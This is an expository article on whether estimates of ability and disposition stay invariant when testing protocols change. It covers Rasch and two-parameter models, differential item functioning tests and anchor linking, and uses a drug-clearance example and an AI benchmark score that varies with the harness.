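# Do estimates of ability and disposition hold when the testing protocol changes?

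## Latent parameters, protocols and what invariance means

A test has measurement invariance when subjects who are equal in the quantity of interest give the same pattern of answers, whichever group they belong to. In a wider sense, the pattern must also stay the same however the tester runs the test. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, need the idea because a test score is only evidence about something that nobody can observe directly, such as a pupil's ability. Pharmacologists face a parallel problem when they estimate from blood samples how fast a patient's body removes a drug, as do AI researchers when they estimate what a system can do from its score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. In all these fields, people make an estimate from observations under one set of conditions and then want to use it under another.

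In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the same set of games under two harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that manages a model's context, tools and actions. Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With it, Astra scored 98.6% at the same effort and 99.9% at a lower one.

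For the medical case, suppose a patient receives a drug by steady drip at 10 milligrams an hour, and the concentration in her blood settles at 2 milligrams per litre. Her doctor then doubles the rate to 20 milligrams an hour, and the concentration settles at 4. Her clearance, the volume of blood that her body frees of the drug each hour, should stay the same when the rate changes. It equals the rate divided by the settled concentration, which is 5 litres an hour both times. If the second concentration had been 6, her clearance would have been 3.3 litres an hour, and a doctor who relied on the first estimate would have overdosed her.

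It is harder to say what should have stayed the same for Astra. The raw score, like the concentration, need not stay fixed. Choosing the model's capability, the natural candidate, assumes that only the model is being measured.

### Subjects, parameters and protocols

A *subject* is the person or AI system being measured. A *latent parameter* is an unobserved quantity of the subject, such as ability or drug clearance, that an analyst estimates by fitting a model to observations. A *protocol* is the set of conditions under which the observations take place. For a school test, these include the instructions, time limit and scoring. For a drug study, they include the dose, the interval between doses and the route of administration. An AI system's *elicitation protocol* consists of the prompt, scaffold, tools, reasoning effort, compute budget and scoring rule.

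The parts of a protocol can interact. Under the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. Under the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings. Someone who tested only with the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters, although scores so close to the ceiling leave little room for a difference to appear.

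With AI systems, the line between subject and protocol is partly a choice. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, treats a single language model as the subject on knowledge benchmarks, but the combination of model and scaffold as the subject on benchmarks where a system acts over many steps. The chapter warns that if the scaffold contributes to differences in scores, the estimated "ability" partly reflects the scaffold. Under the second convention, Astra with one harness and Astra with the other are two subjects, so their abilities need not be the same. Their different scores are then no longer puzzling, but there is no justification for quoting either one as Astra's capability.

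An *ability*, which AI researchers usually call a *capability*, is a latent parameter for which more always raises the chance of success. A *disposition*, or propensity, is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a subject can have too much or too little of it for the task at hand. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these options pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A system that is too willing to take risks fails by choosing the $500, and one that is not willing enough fails by choosing the $10.

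### The response curve

To get from a latent parameter to something observable, an analyst needs a rule that gives the probability of each response. The most common rule for right-or-wrong items is the two-parameter logistic model, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, trace to work by Allan Birnbaum in 1968:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

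Here θ is the subject's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the probability is one half. For θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, it is σ(1), or 0.73. Raising b to 1 lowers it to 0.5. Keeping b at 0 and doubling a raises it to 0.88, because an item with higher discrimination better separates subjects above its difficulty from those below.

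*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. It fits 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, giving each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A disposition needs a curve that rises and then falls again. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two logistic curves, one for the lower limit of the acceptable range and one for the upper:

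P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_lower)) · σ(a(b_upper − θ))

They then adjust A and a so that the peak reaches 1 and the probability at each limit stays near one half. In their illustration of the risk question, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a starting value of a = 1, the adjusted formula gives a success probability of 1 at −1, about 0.54 at 1, and only 0.04 at both 3 and −5. Two systems with opposite dispositions can therefore have identical scores on this item, and distinguishing them requires items with other limits. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve.

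### The formal definition

Write Y for a subject's responses. A test is measurement invariant across protocols if

P(Y | θ, protocol) = P(Y | θ)

for every value of θ, every protocol in the comparison and every possible response. Once an analyst knows θ, learning which protocol the tester used adds nothing to the prediction of the responses. For the logistic model this means that each item keeps the same a and the same b.

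Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, states the condition as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the observed scores, w is the latent variables and v is a characteristic that could be used to select a subpopulation. He credits the definition to Gideon Mellenbergh, who introduced it in 1989. Meredith ordinarily had characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity in mind for v, but he called their precise nature immaterial, so v can formally be a protocol instead. The interpretation changes a little, because a person ordinarily belongs to only one of the groups being compared, whereas a tester can give the same person both protocols, and that person may learn or tire in between.

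Two qualifications in Meredith's paper also apply to protocols. Invariance between men and women does not guarantee invariance once each sex is split by age. Similarly, two harnesses could look equivalent when results are pooled across reasoning efforts but still differ at a particular effort. Meredith also defines a weaker form of invariance, which requires only that the average response and the spread around it depend on nothing but the latent variables. He includes the spread for fairness, because if scores vary more in one group, equally qualified applicants have unequal chances of selection even when their expected scores are equal.

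Groups can differ in their scores even when invariance holds. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish *item bias*, where people with equal trait levels respond differently, from *impact*, where the groups differ in the trait itself. The same distinction applies to changes in protocol. A noisy room might make every question harder for pupils whose ability is unchanged, while a week of teaching between two sittings raises their ability and leaves the difficulty of the questions as it was.

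Fitting the model also does not establish that invariance holds. Rupp notes in the dissertation *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models* that it is not uncommon for researchers to treat invariance as a guaranteed property of item response theory (IRT) models, the family that includes the logistic curve. The formula σ(a(θ − b)) has no term for the protocol, so fitting it to combined results from several protocols assumes that the protocol makes no difference. For example, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the scores they took from outside sources generally do not come from one common scaffold per benchmark. Any effect of the scaffold must then end up in a model's capability estimate, in a benchmark's difficulty estimate or in the error.

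### Four claims that need separating

Saying that an estimate "holds" under a new protocol can mean that the items behave the same, that the subject's parameter is the same, that the order of subjects is the same, or that the estimate predicts results under the new protocol. Only the claim about items is measurement invariance in the formal sense. The claim about prediction is *parameter transfer*, which is usually what a doctor or an evaluator needs.

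In an invented example, three pupils sit a written mathematics test with a calculator under protocol A. Every item has difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1. Protocol B takes the calculator away, which raises the difficulty of every item by 2 for all three pupils. Protocol C is an oral examination. The questions are no harder, but Ana freezes when she has to speak, so her θ falls to 0, while Cleo thinks better aloud and her θ rises to 2.

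| Pupil | θ under A | Success under A | Success under B | Success under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Under B the pupils keep their order, but all their success rates change. A teacher who used the results from A to predict those under B would overstate every pupil's chance of success by between 38 and 46 percentage points. The gaps between pupils change too. Ben's success rate is closer to Ana's under A and closer to Cleo's under B, though nobody's ability has changed. But if Ben alone sits the test both ways, the teacher learns that the items are harder by 2 under B and can work out the other two results exactly. Prediction is therefore possible even when the items behave differently, as long as the teacher knows how their behaviour changes.

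Under C the average success rate is 0.70, as it was under A, and the pupils' order is reversed. The items still have b = 0 and a = 1, so the formal definition holds for each pupil's θ at the time of testing. But the pupils' θ values have changed by different amounts, which is a *subject-by-protocol interaction*. Testing only Ben under both protocols would now be misleading, because he shows no change and the teacher would wrongly assume the same of the other two.

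If the response curve was right to begin with, the prediction follows when the items behave the same and the subject's parameter is also the same. Neither of these two conditions is enough alone. It is hard to tell from responses which one has failed, because the curve depends only on the difference between θ and b. Ana's result of 0.50 would be the same whether her ability fell by 2 or the questions became harder for her by 2, so telling these apart requires further assumptions about the scale.

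The order of subjects can also survive because scores measure standing within a group. Borsboom and colleagues imagine a questionnaire about height with the item "I would do well on a basketball team". Women compare themselves with other women and men with other men, so a woman is more likely to agree than a man of the same height, which makes the item a biased measure of height. But men and women who are equally far above the average of their own sex, in standard deviations, are equally likely to agree, so the item does measure relative height. An item cannot measure both absolute and relative height without bias when the average or the spread of heights differs between the groups. Similarly, a percentile rank on a test may accurately show where someone stands among people who took the same version, but it doesn't show how they would compare with people who took another.

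### When one number stands for the subject

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. A shift common to all subjects preserves their ranking but moves every score relative to a fixed threshold. A school that wants its ten best mathematicians can therefore use protocol B, since it needs only the ranking. Protocol B is unsuitable for an examining board with a fixed pass mark, a doctor who must choose a dose, or a regulator who wants to know whether an AI system exceeds some level of capability, because each of them compares a single subject with a fixed threshold.

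Public comparisons of Astra's scores showed this confusion. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that the widely shared comparison after the launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed. Under the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, a gap of about 55 points instead of 92. Astra leads either way, but the comparison seemed to show how large the advance was, and that depends on the harness used for Astra.

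Neither Sol's low score nor Astra's high one is a fixed property of the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. It argues that these settings match the way its products run, which is a good reason to prefer them for forecasting how the model will do in those products. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company's model, which suits a comparison between models. The foundation has said that it will report both results on its leaderboard from now on and name the harness used for each.

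## How response models separate the subject from the test

A pupil who moves to an easier test will score higher without having learned anything, so comparing her results requires removing the effect of each test's difficulty. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch found a class of models that makes this possible. *On Specific Objectivity* (Rasch, 1977) traces the idea to a 1951 investigation for the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs into how reading ability had developed in 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties. They had taken reading tests throughout their school years, but on harder texts as they improved, so their error counts were not comparable.

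In January 1952 about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three texts. Rasch saw that their error counts on neighbouring texts were roughly proportional, so he modelled the expected number of errors as the product of one number for the reader and one for the text. In 1959 he explained the same model, applied to reading speed, to the economist Ragnar Frisch. If a pupil reads 100 words from two equally easy texts, the chance that 55 of them come from the first text equals the chance of 55 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. This is true for every pupil because the number for the reader cancels out of the calculation. Frisch repeatedly called this "most interesting", which led Rasch to ask in which other models the reader's number cancels out.

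### How ability cancels

For right-or-wrong items, the Rasch model is the logistic curve with the same discrimination, a = 1, for every item:

P(success) = σ(θ − b) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Suppose a subject answers two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂. Suppose also that, for a subject of given ability, success on one item does not change the chance of success on the other. The analyst can then multiply the probabilities. With D = (1 + e^(θ − b₁))(1 + e^(θ − b₂)), this gives

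P(only item 1 solved) = e^(θ − b₁) / D

P(only item 2 solved) = e^(θ − b₂) / D

Among subjects who solved exactly one of the two items, the probability that it was item 1 is the first expression divided by the sum of both:

P(item 1, given exactly one) = e^(θ − b₁) / (e^(θ − b₁) + e^(θ − b₂)) = e^(−b₁) / (e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂)) = σ(b₂ − b₁)

D cancels because it divides every term, and e^θ cancels because it multiplies every term, so the probability depends only on the two difficulties. If b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, the probability is σ(1), or 0.73. A strong subject will often solve both items and a weak subject will often solve neither, but when either subject solves exactly one, it is item 1 in 73% of cases.

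This gives a way to estimate difficulties without knowing anyone's ability. *Invariance of comparisons* (Tutz, 2024) describes comparing the number of people who solved only item 1 with the number who solved only item 2. If the numbers are 73 and 27, the estimated gap in difficulty is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Ability cancels in the same way for a whole test. Among people with the same total score, the probability of each pattern of right and wrong answers depends only on the difficulties.

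The mirror result compares two subjects on one item. If exactly one of them solved it, the probability that it was subject 1 is

P(subject 1, given exactly one) = e^(θ₁) / (e^(θ₁) + e^(θ₂)) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂)

and the item's difficulty has cancelled. Take Ana and Ben, the pupils with abilities of 2 and 1 on the written mathematics test. Of the items that only one of them solves, Ana should solve 73%. Taking the calculator away makes every item harder by 2 and lowers both pupils' scores, but this share stays at 73%. In the oral examination, where Ana's θ falls to 0 and Ben's stays at 1, her share drops to 27%. The comparison between the two pupils is therefore unaffected by a change in the items' difficulty, but not by a change in the pupils themselves.

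### Specific objectivity

Rasch called a comparison of two subjects *specifically objective* if its result does not depend on which items the tester used or on which other subjects took part. He imagined dropping a heavy ashtray and a light one from six heights. Both survive the two lowest drops and both break at the two highest, but only the heavy one survives the middle drops. If a tester tries only one height, whether the heavy ashtray outlasts the light one depends on that height. Rasch called such a comparison local. The Rasch model avoids this because the gap between two subjects, θ₁ − θ₂, is the same whichever item the analyst uses to estimate it.

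The word "specific" limits the claim to a stated *frame of reference*, meaning a particular collection of subjects, items and possible outcomes. Rasch gave an example from physics, in which the ratio of a gas's pressures at two absolute temperatures is the same at every volume, provided the amount of gas is fixed. An experiment shows this only for the gas and the amount tested, and further experiments are needed to show that it holds for others. Rasch warned that a relationship may change its character totally when a factor the experimenter had held constant takes a new value.

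Most testing leaves the protocol outside the frame of reference. A set of items given with one time limit and one set of instructions can fit the Rasch model perfectly, so that comparisons of subjects do not depend on the choice of items. Those comparisons might still differ under another time limit. To find out, someone has to vary the limit and include it in the frame of reference.

### Separation outside the Rasch model

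Many psychometricians have regarded separability as peculiar to Rasch models. Tutz argues that they have confused a property of the model with a property of one method of estimation. Suppose P(success) = F(θ − b), where F is any strictly increasing curve that runs from 0 to 1. Applying the inverse of F to the success probabilities p₁ and p₂ of one person on two items gives

F⁻¹(p₁) − F⁻¹(p₂) = b₂ − b₁

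and the person's ability has disappeared again. F could be the cumulative normal curve, for example, which typically fits test data about as well as the logistic one.

However, an analyst observes right and wrong answers, not probabilities. The total score contains everything the answers reveal about ability only when the curve is logistic, which allows the exact cancellation above. For other curves, Tutz replaces each 0 with a slightly larger value and each 1 with a slightly smaller one, so that F⁻¹ is finite, and combines the results over people and pairs of items. In simulations with 100 people and data that followed the Rasch model, this estimator missed the true difficulties by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.23 for the standard method. It is an approximation even with unlimited data. Under the Rasch model, when the true gap between two items doubles from 1 to 2, the quantity the estimator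 is based on grows only by a factor of about 1.65. Tutz claims that separation does not require the logistic curve, but not that this estimator is the best possible.

Tutz also corrects a common misreading of the Rasch result. The accuracy of the difficulty estimates still depends on who takes the test, even though the formula for estimating them contains no abilities. With the standard method, the average error rose from 0.23 to 0.31 when the simulated sample was mostly very able people. Such people usually solve both items of a pair, so they provide little information about which is harder.

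All these models have one number per item. When items also differ in discrimination, the simple cancellation fails. For example, suppose two items have difficulty 0, but the first has discrimination a = 1 and the second has a = 2. Among subjects with θ = 1 who solve exactly one item, 27% solve the first, compared with 73% among those with θ = −1. Which item looks easier therefore depends on who takes the test. *Child development with the D-score*, a work on turning children's developmental milestones into a measurement scale, lists Engelhard's five criteria for invariant measurement, one of which is that an easier item must be easier for everybody. Items whose curves cross violate this criterion.

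### Invariance in the two-parameter model

The two-parameter model can still have invariant parameters, though in a looser sense. Multiply every ability and every difficulty by a positive number s, add c, and divide every discrimination by s:

θ* = sθ + c, b* = sb + c, a* = a / s

Then a*(θ* − b*) = a(θ − b), so every probability stays the same. With s = 2 and c = 3, a subject with θ = 1 facing an item with b = 0 and a = 1 becomes a subject with θ = 5 facing an item with b = 3 and a = 0.5. The probability of success is 0.73 in both descriptions. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst must choose them, much as someone reporting a temperature chooses between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

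Analysts often set the average ability in their own sample to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If a second sample has the same spread but an average ability one unit higher, an item with difficulty 0 in the first analysis will have difficulty −1 in the second, although the item hasn't changed. Invariance in this model therefore means that one linear change, with the same s and c for every item, converts the true parameters for one sample into those for the other. Estimates will scatter around that line because samples are finite.

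Even this holds only if the model describes the responses accurately. Suppose pupils who do not know the answer to a multiple-choice question guess correctly a quarter of the time. The two-parameter curve falls towards zero for weak pupils, but their real success rate levels off at 25%. An analyst who fits the curve to a weak class will estimate lower discrimination for the same questions than one who fits it to a strong class, because the classes lie on different parts of the true curve.

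Invariance therefore needs checking in each application. Rupp found that correlating the item parameters from two groups is not a sufficient check, because it misses differences that apply to the whole group. If every item is harder by 2 in one group, the correlation is still exactly 1. A high correlation can also hide a change in a single item. For example, if ten items have difficulties spaced evenly from −2.25 to 2.25, and only the item at 0.25 changes, becoming harder by 1, the correlation between the old and new difficulties is 0.98.

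In *ROAR-CAT*, a study of an adaptive computer test of reading, item difficulties from a calibration group correlated between 0.82 and 0.93 with those from three school samples. The study points out that even perfect invariance would give a correlation below 1, because each estimate contains sampling error. The figures are good evidence that the items kept roughly the same order of difficulty across very different groups of children. But correlations cannot show whether all the items were harder for one group than for equally able children in another.

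The harm done by a failure of invariance depends partly on how many items it affects. Rupp and Zumbo (2003), in *Which Model is Best?*, studied *item parameter drift*, in which an item's difficulty changes between one calibration and the next. They calculated how far drift moves the probability of success and judged the biases minor in most practically relevant circumstances. If an item with a discrimination of 1.5 becomes harder by 0.6, the probability of success on it falls by as much as 22 percentage points. But if the other thirty-nine items on the test have not changed, the expected total falls by less than a quarter of a mark. A new protocol may make all forty items harder by that much, and the expected total could then fall by almost nine marks. The result for drift therefore does not carry over to a protocol that affects the whole test.

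### What the responses cannot decide

Suppose a change of protocol lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1 for every subject on every item. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds equal θ − b, the subject's ability minus the item's difficulty. For a subject with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0, the chance of success falls from 0.73 to 0.50. As with Ana's result earlier, a fall in ability of 1 and a rise in difficulty of 1 explain this equally well, and so does any mixture, such as a fall of 0.4 and a rise of 0.6. These explanations all predict the same chance of success for every subject on every item, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

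Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that the same ambiguity arises when two groups differ and some items have *differential item functioning* (DIF), meaning that they are easier or harder in one group, or under one protocol, for subjects of equal ability. An analyst can shift a group's average ability by any amount and adjust every item's DIF to compensate, without changing the predicted responses. The data determine only how items change relative to each other. If item 5 became easier by 0.8 compared with item 1, the analyst can detect that difference but cannot tell which of the two items changed.

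The choice between these accounts matters for every prediction except how subjects will do on the same items under the new protocol. If pupils do badly in an evening sitting because they are tired, they should also do badly on other tests that evening. If the cause is a badly printed booklet, they should do as well as usual on a clearly printed test. A second test could distinguish the two causes, but only if its items are known to work the same way in the evening as in the morning.

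### Anchors, common subjects and random assignment

*Anchor items* are items that the analyst assumes behave the same under both protocols. In the Rasch model, fixing the difficulty of one anchor rules out any further shift. In the two-parameter model, the analyst also has to fix the unit of the scale. Wallin and Huang stress that using an item as an anchor to connect two scales does not make it invariant.

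They illustrate the danger with five items. Items 4 and 5 are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8, and the other three are unchanged. An analyst who wrongly chooses item 5 as the anchor will overestimate the second group's average ability by 0.8. Items 1 to 3 will then seem harder for that group by 0.8, and item 4 by 0.2. This false account fits the responses as well as the true one.

Some methods look for anchors in the data instead of choosing them beforehand. One rule chooses the shift that minimizes the total absolute DIF across items. In the example this gives the correct answer, because most of the items did not change. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out that many methods of this kind implicitly assume that many items are free of DIF. That is reasonable when a few questions have translated badly, but not when a protocol affects every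 item, as removing calculators from an arithmetic test might. The rule would then treat the typical change as a loss of ability and report DIF only for the items that departed from it. All statistical tests of DIF need some assumption of this kind to fix the scale.

The design of a study can supply information that anchors cannot. *The Equivalence of LLTMs Depends on the Design* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) considers three items taken by two groups of children. Items 2 and 3 differ in difficulty by the same amount in both groups, while item 1 is easier than item 2 in the first group and harder in the second. An analyst can anchor the scale on items 2 and 3 and conclude that item 1 became harder, or anchor it on item 1 and conclude that the other two became easier. If the groups may differ in ability, the two analyses fit equally well in large samples but give different estimates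 of the second group's abilities. If both groups are random samples from one population, they should be equally able, so the analyst can compare their success rates directly to see whether success fell on item 1 or rose on items 2 and 3.

Random assignment of subjects to protocols puts an analyst in this position. This works only if the groups are large enough for chance differences to be small, and if subjects do not drop out of one protocol more than the other. Random assignment gives an average effect, so two random groups of pupils like Ana and Cleo would have shown no change in the oral examination, even though Ana did worse and Cleo did better.

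Testing the same subjects under both protocols can reveal those opposite changes if each subject answers enough items. Bechger and colleagues show that when the same people answer the same items twice, the size of a uniform shift between the two occasions is identifiable. This assumes that nothing else changed in between. But people remember questions and get tired, so testers often give half the subjects the protocols in reverse order. The effect of practice then cancels out of the average difference between protocols, if it is equally large in both orders.

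Random assignment and common subjects show how large a protocol's effect is, but not whether a uniform shift is a change in the subjects' ability or in the items' difficulty. Bechger and colleagues describe the shift as a change in everyone's ability, but their equations would be the same if every item had become harder by that amount. To call it a change in difficulty, an analyst has to adopt the convention that ability stays constant across protocols, or find anchors that the protocol is known not to affect.

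### Putting two sets of difficulties on one scale

Suppose one group of pupils takes a test on paper and a different group takes a test on a computer. The tests share three items. An analyst fits the Rasch model to each group separately and sets each group's average ability to 0.

| Anchor item | Difficulty, paper scale | Difficulty, computer scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
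| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The average difference is 0.6, so the analyst adds 0.6 to every number on the computer scale. An item with a difficulty of 0.9 that only the computer group answered moves to 1.5 on the paper scale. A pupil in that group with an ability of 0.5 moves to 1.1, and the group's average moves from 0 to 0.6. If the anchors are sound, the computer group is on average 0.6 more able than the paper group. In the two-parameter model, the scales may also differ in their unit. The analyst can then first estimate s by dividing the spread of the anchors' difficulties on one scale by their spread on the other, and then work out c.

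Now suppose item 3 contains a diagram that is hard to read on screen, which raises its difficulty there by 0.9. Its value on the computer scale becomes 1.3 and its difference becomes −0.2. The average difference drops to 0.3, so the analyst underestimates every pupil in the computer group by 0.3. But the differences are now 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, so a careful analyst has a reason to inspect item 3.

A protocol effect that is the same for every item does not make the anchors disagree. If working on screen makes every item harder by 0.6, the three anchors have difficulties of −1.0, 0.3 and 1.0 on the computer scale. These match the paper scale almost perfectly, and the average difference is 0. The analyst concludes that the two groups are equally able, when the computer group is better by 0.6. Agreement among the anchors shows that they moved together, which would also happen if the protocol had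 affected them all equally.

AI benchmarks that change over time need the same procedure. Stanford AIMS Lab cites LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of problems from programming contests. Its table of results covers 72 models and 1,055 problems but is 88.8% full, because older models attempted earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. The problems that both old and new models attempted can serve as anchors if each is equally hard for an old and a new model of the same capability. That condition is doubtful if newer models have trained on published problems and their solutions. The shared problems would then be easier for the newer models, and a link through them would overstate how much more capable those models are.

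## Tests of whether items behave the same under two protocols

Psychometricians use two families of statistical tests to check whether anchors and other items behave the same under two protocols. Factor analysis examines a whole questionnaire in stages, while tests for differential item functioning (DIF) examine one item at a time. Researchers mostly use them to compare groups of people, such as speakers of two languages, but the same calculations work when each group has taken a different version of a test. In *Differential item functioning analysis in large scale assessments*, for example, Calderón, Rodríguez and Cervantes looked for DIF between two forms of the mathematics test in SABER 11, a large Colombian assessment.

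### The factor-analytic sequence

Factor analysis suits items with graded answers, such as ratings from 1 to 5 or essay marks out of 20. It treats the score x on each item as a straight-line function of the latent parameter:

x = τ + λθ + e

The intercept τ is the expected score of a subject with θ = 0. The loading λ is how many points the expected score rises for each unit of θ, so it corresponds to discrimination in the logistic model. The residual e covers everything else that affects the answer, including chance. An analyst fits this equation to the data from both protocols in stages, each requiring more of its parameters to be equal across the two.

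| Stage | What the analyst holds equal | Comparison this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which latent parameter | None of amounts, only of the test's structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Spread of the latent parameter |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average of the latent parameter |
| Strict | The residual variances as well | Spread of the raw scores, in addition to their averages |

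Suppose a pupil's expected mark for a handwritten essay is 10 + 2θ, where θ is the pupil's ability. If typing changes this to 10 + θ, metric invariance fails, because the gap between two pupils one unit of ability apart shrinks from 2 marks to 1. If typing changes it to 8 + 2θ, the loadings are equal but scalar invariance fails. Every pupil's expected mark falls by 2, so comparing average marks would underestimate the typists' ability by one unit. If typing only makes the marks less consistent, averages remain comparable, but equally able typists will get a wider range of marks.

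Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) point out in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* that equal loadings alone do not make relationships with other variables comparable, although many researchers believe they do. Comparing the link between age and attitudes to immigration, for example, also requires that age affects the answers only through the attitude, and not through the wording of a particular question.

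Analysts decide whether a stage has passed by comparing its fit with that of the previous stage. The chi-square statistic measures how far the averages and covariances implied by the model lie from those in the data. Adding equality constraints can only raise it, and if the constraints are true, the expected rise is about 1 for each of them. A much larger rise suggests the constraints are false. But in a sample of many thousands, even a trivial difference produces a large rise, so analysts also use indices that depend less on sample size. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and a value of about 0.05 indicates a close fit and 0.08 a reasonable one. The comparative fit index (CFI) is near 1 when the model explains almost all the covariation between items. Many analysts reject a stage if the CFI falls by more than 0.01. These cut-offs are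 conventions, and different indices can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Item-level tests usually deal with right-or-wrong answers. Guastadisegni, Cagnone and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Lagrange Multiplier Test for Assessing Measurement Invariance*, write the possible differences between two groups in one equation. For protocols, let g be 0 under A and 1 under B:

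log-odds of success = α₀ + α₁θ + γ₁g + γ₂gθ

If γ₁ and γ₂ are both zero, the item has no DIF. If only γ₁ differs from zero, the DIF is *uniform*, meaning the protocol changes the log-odds by the same amount at every level of ability. If γ₂ also differs from zero, the DIF is *non-uniform*, and the size of the effect depends on the subject's ability.

Non-uniform DIF can change direction as ability increases. Suppose an item has difficulty 0 under both protocols, but its discrimination is 1 under A and 2 under B. A subject with θ = −1 succeeds less often under B than under A (12% versus 27%), while a subject with θ = 1 succeeds more often (88% versus 73%). An analyst who compared only the overall success rates might conclude that the protocol made no difference.

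### A Mantel-Haenszel example

Since nobody can observe θ, the Mantel-Haenszel method compares subjects who have the same total score on the test. In this example, 400 pupils fall into two strata, though a real analysis would normally use more strata.

| Stratum | Passed under A | Passed under B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 2.00 |
| High total score | 80 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 2.25 |

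In the low stratum, the odds of passing are 40 to 60 under A and 25 to 75 under B, and their ratio is (40 × 75) / (60 × 25) = 2. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the strata by adding up the numerators and the denominators separately, after dividing each product by the number of pupils in its stratum:

(40 × 75/200 + 80 × 36/200) / (60 × 25/200 + 20 × 64/200) = 29.4 / 13.9 = 2.12

Among pupils with similar total scores, the odds of passing this item are therefore about twice as high under A.

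The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35. The result here is −1.76, and the minus sign means the item is harder under B. ETS puts an item in class A, for negligible DIF, if the figure is smaller than 1 in size or does not differ significantly from 0. Class C, for large DIF, requires a size of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1. All other items go in class B. The example is large enough for class C, but its standard error is about 0.53, so its size is not significantly greater than 1 and the item goes in class B. With twice as many pupils and the same percentages, it would be in class C. In *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, Zwick (2012) considers both the strictness of the flagging rules and the minimum sample sizes.

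If an analyst tests 100 unaffected items at the 5% level, even a sound test will flag about five by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* describes simulations in which the Mantel-Haenszel procedure behaved as statistical theory predicts, and warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable proportion of the flags could be false. A stricter threshold would remove some false flags but miss more of the items that really have DIF.

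The method can miss non-uniform DIF because it averages over the strata. If the item with unequal discriminations had pass rates of 27% and 12% in the low stratum and 73% and 88% in the high one, with 100 pupils from each group in each stratum, the combined odds ratio would be exactly 1.

### Regression and likelihood tests

Logistic regression can detect effects that change direction. It uses the equation for uniform and non-uniform DIF, with the total score in place of θ. In the two strata of the ETS example, protocol B lowers the log-odds by an estimated 0.75, the logarithm of 2.12. The interaction between protocol and score is close to zero, so the DIF is uniform. For the item whose effects cancelled, the interaction is large and statistically significant.

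An analyst can test the protocol terms in three ways. A *likelihood-ratio test* fits the model with and without these terms and compares how probable the observed answers are under each version. A *Wald test* fits only the version with the terms and compares each estimated effect with its standard error. A *Lagrange multiplier test*, also known as a score test, fits only the version without the terms and calculates how quickly the fit would start to improve if they were added. For uniform DIF in the ETS example, the three statistics are about 11.5, 11.2 and 11.4, all above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

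The same tests work in item response models, where the analyst estimates ability instead of matching on the total score. The Lagrange multiplier test is especially convenient for long tests because the analyst can check every item after fitting one model. Its accuracy depends on the rest of the model being right. Guastadisegni and colleagues simulated tests in which pairs of items were related for reasons other than ability, as two questions about the same passage might be, and tests in which ability did not follow a normal distribution. Four versions of the Lagrange multiplier test performed well when these departures were mild. Strongly related items led to too many false positives, and a strongly non-normal distribution of ability made real DIF harder to detect in small samples.

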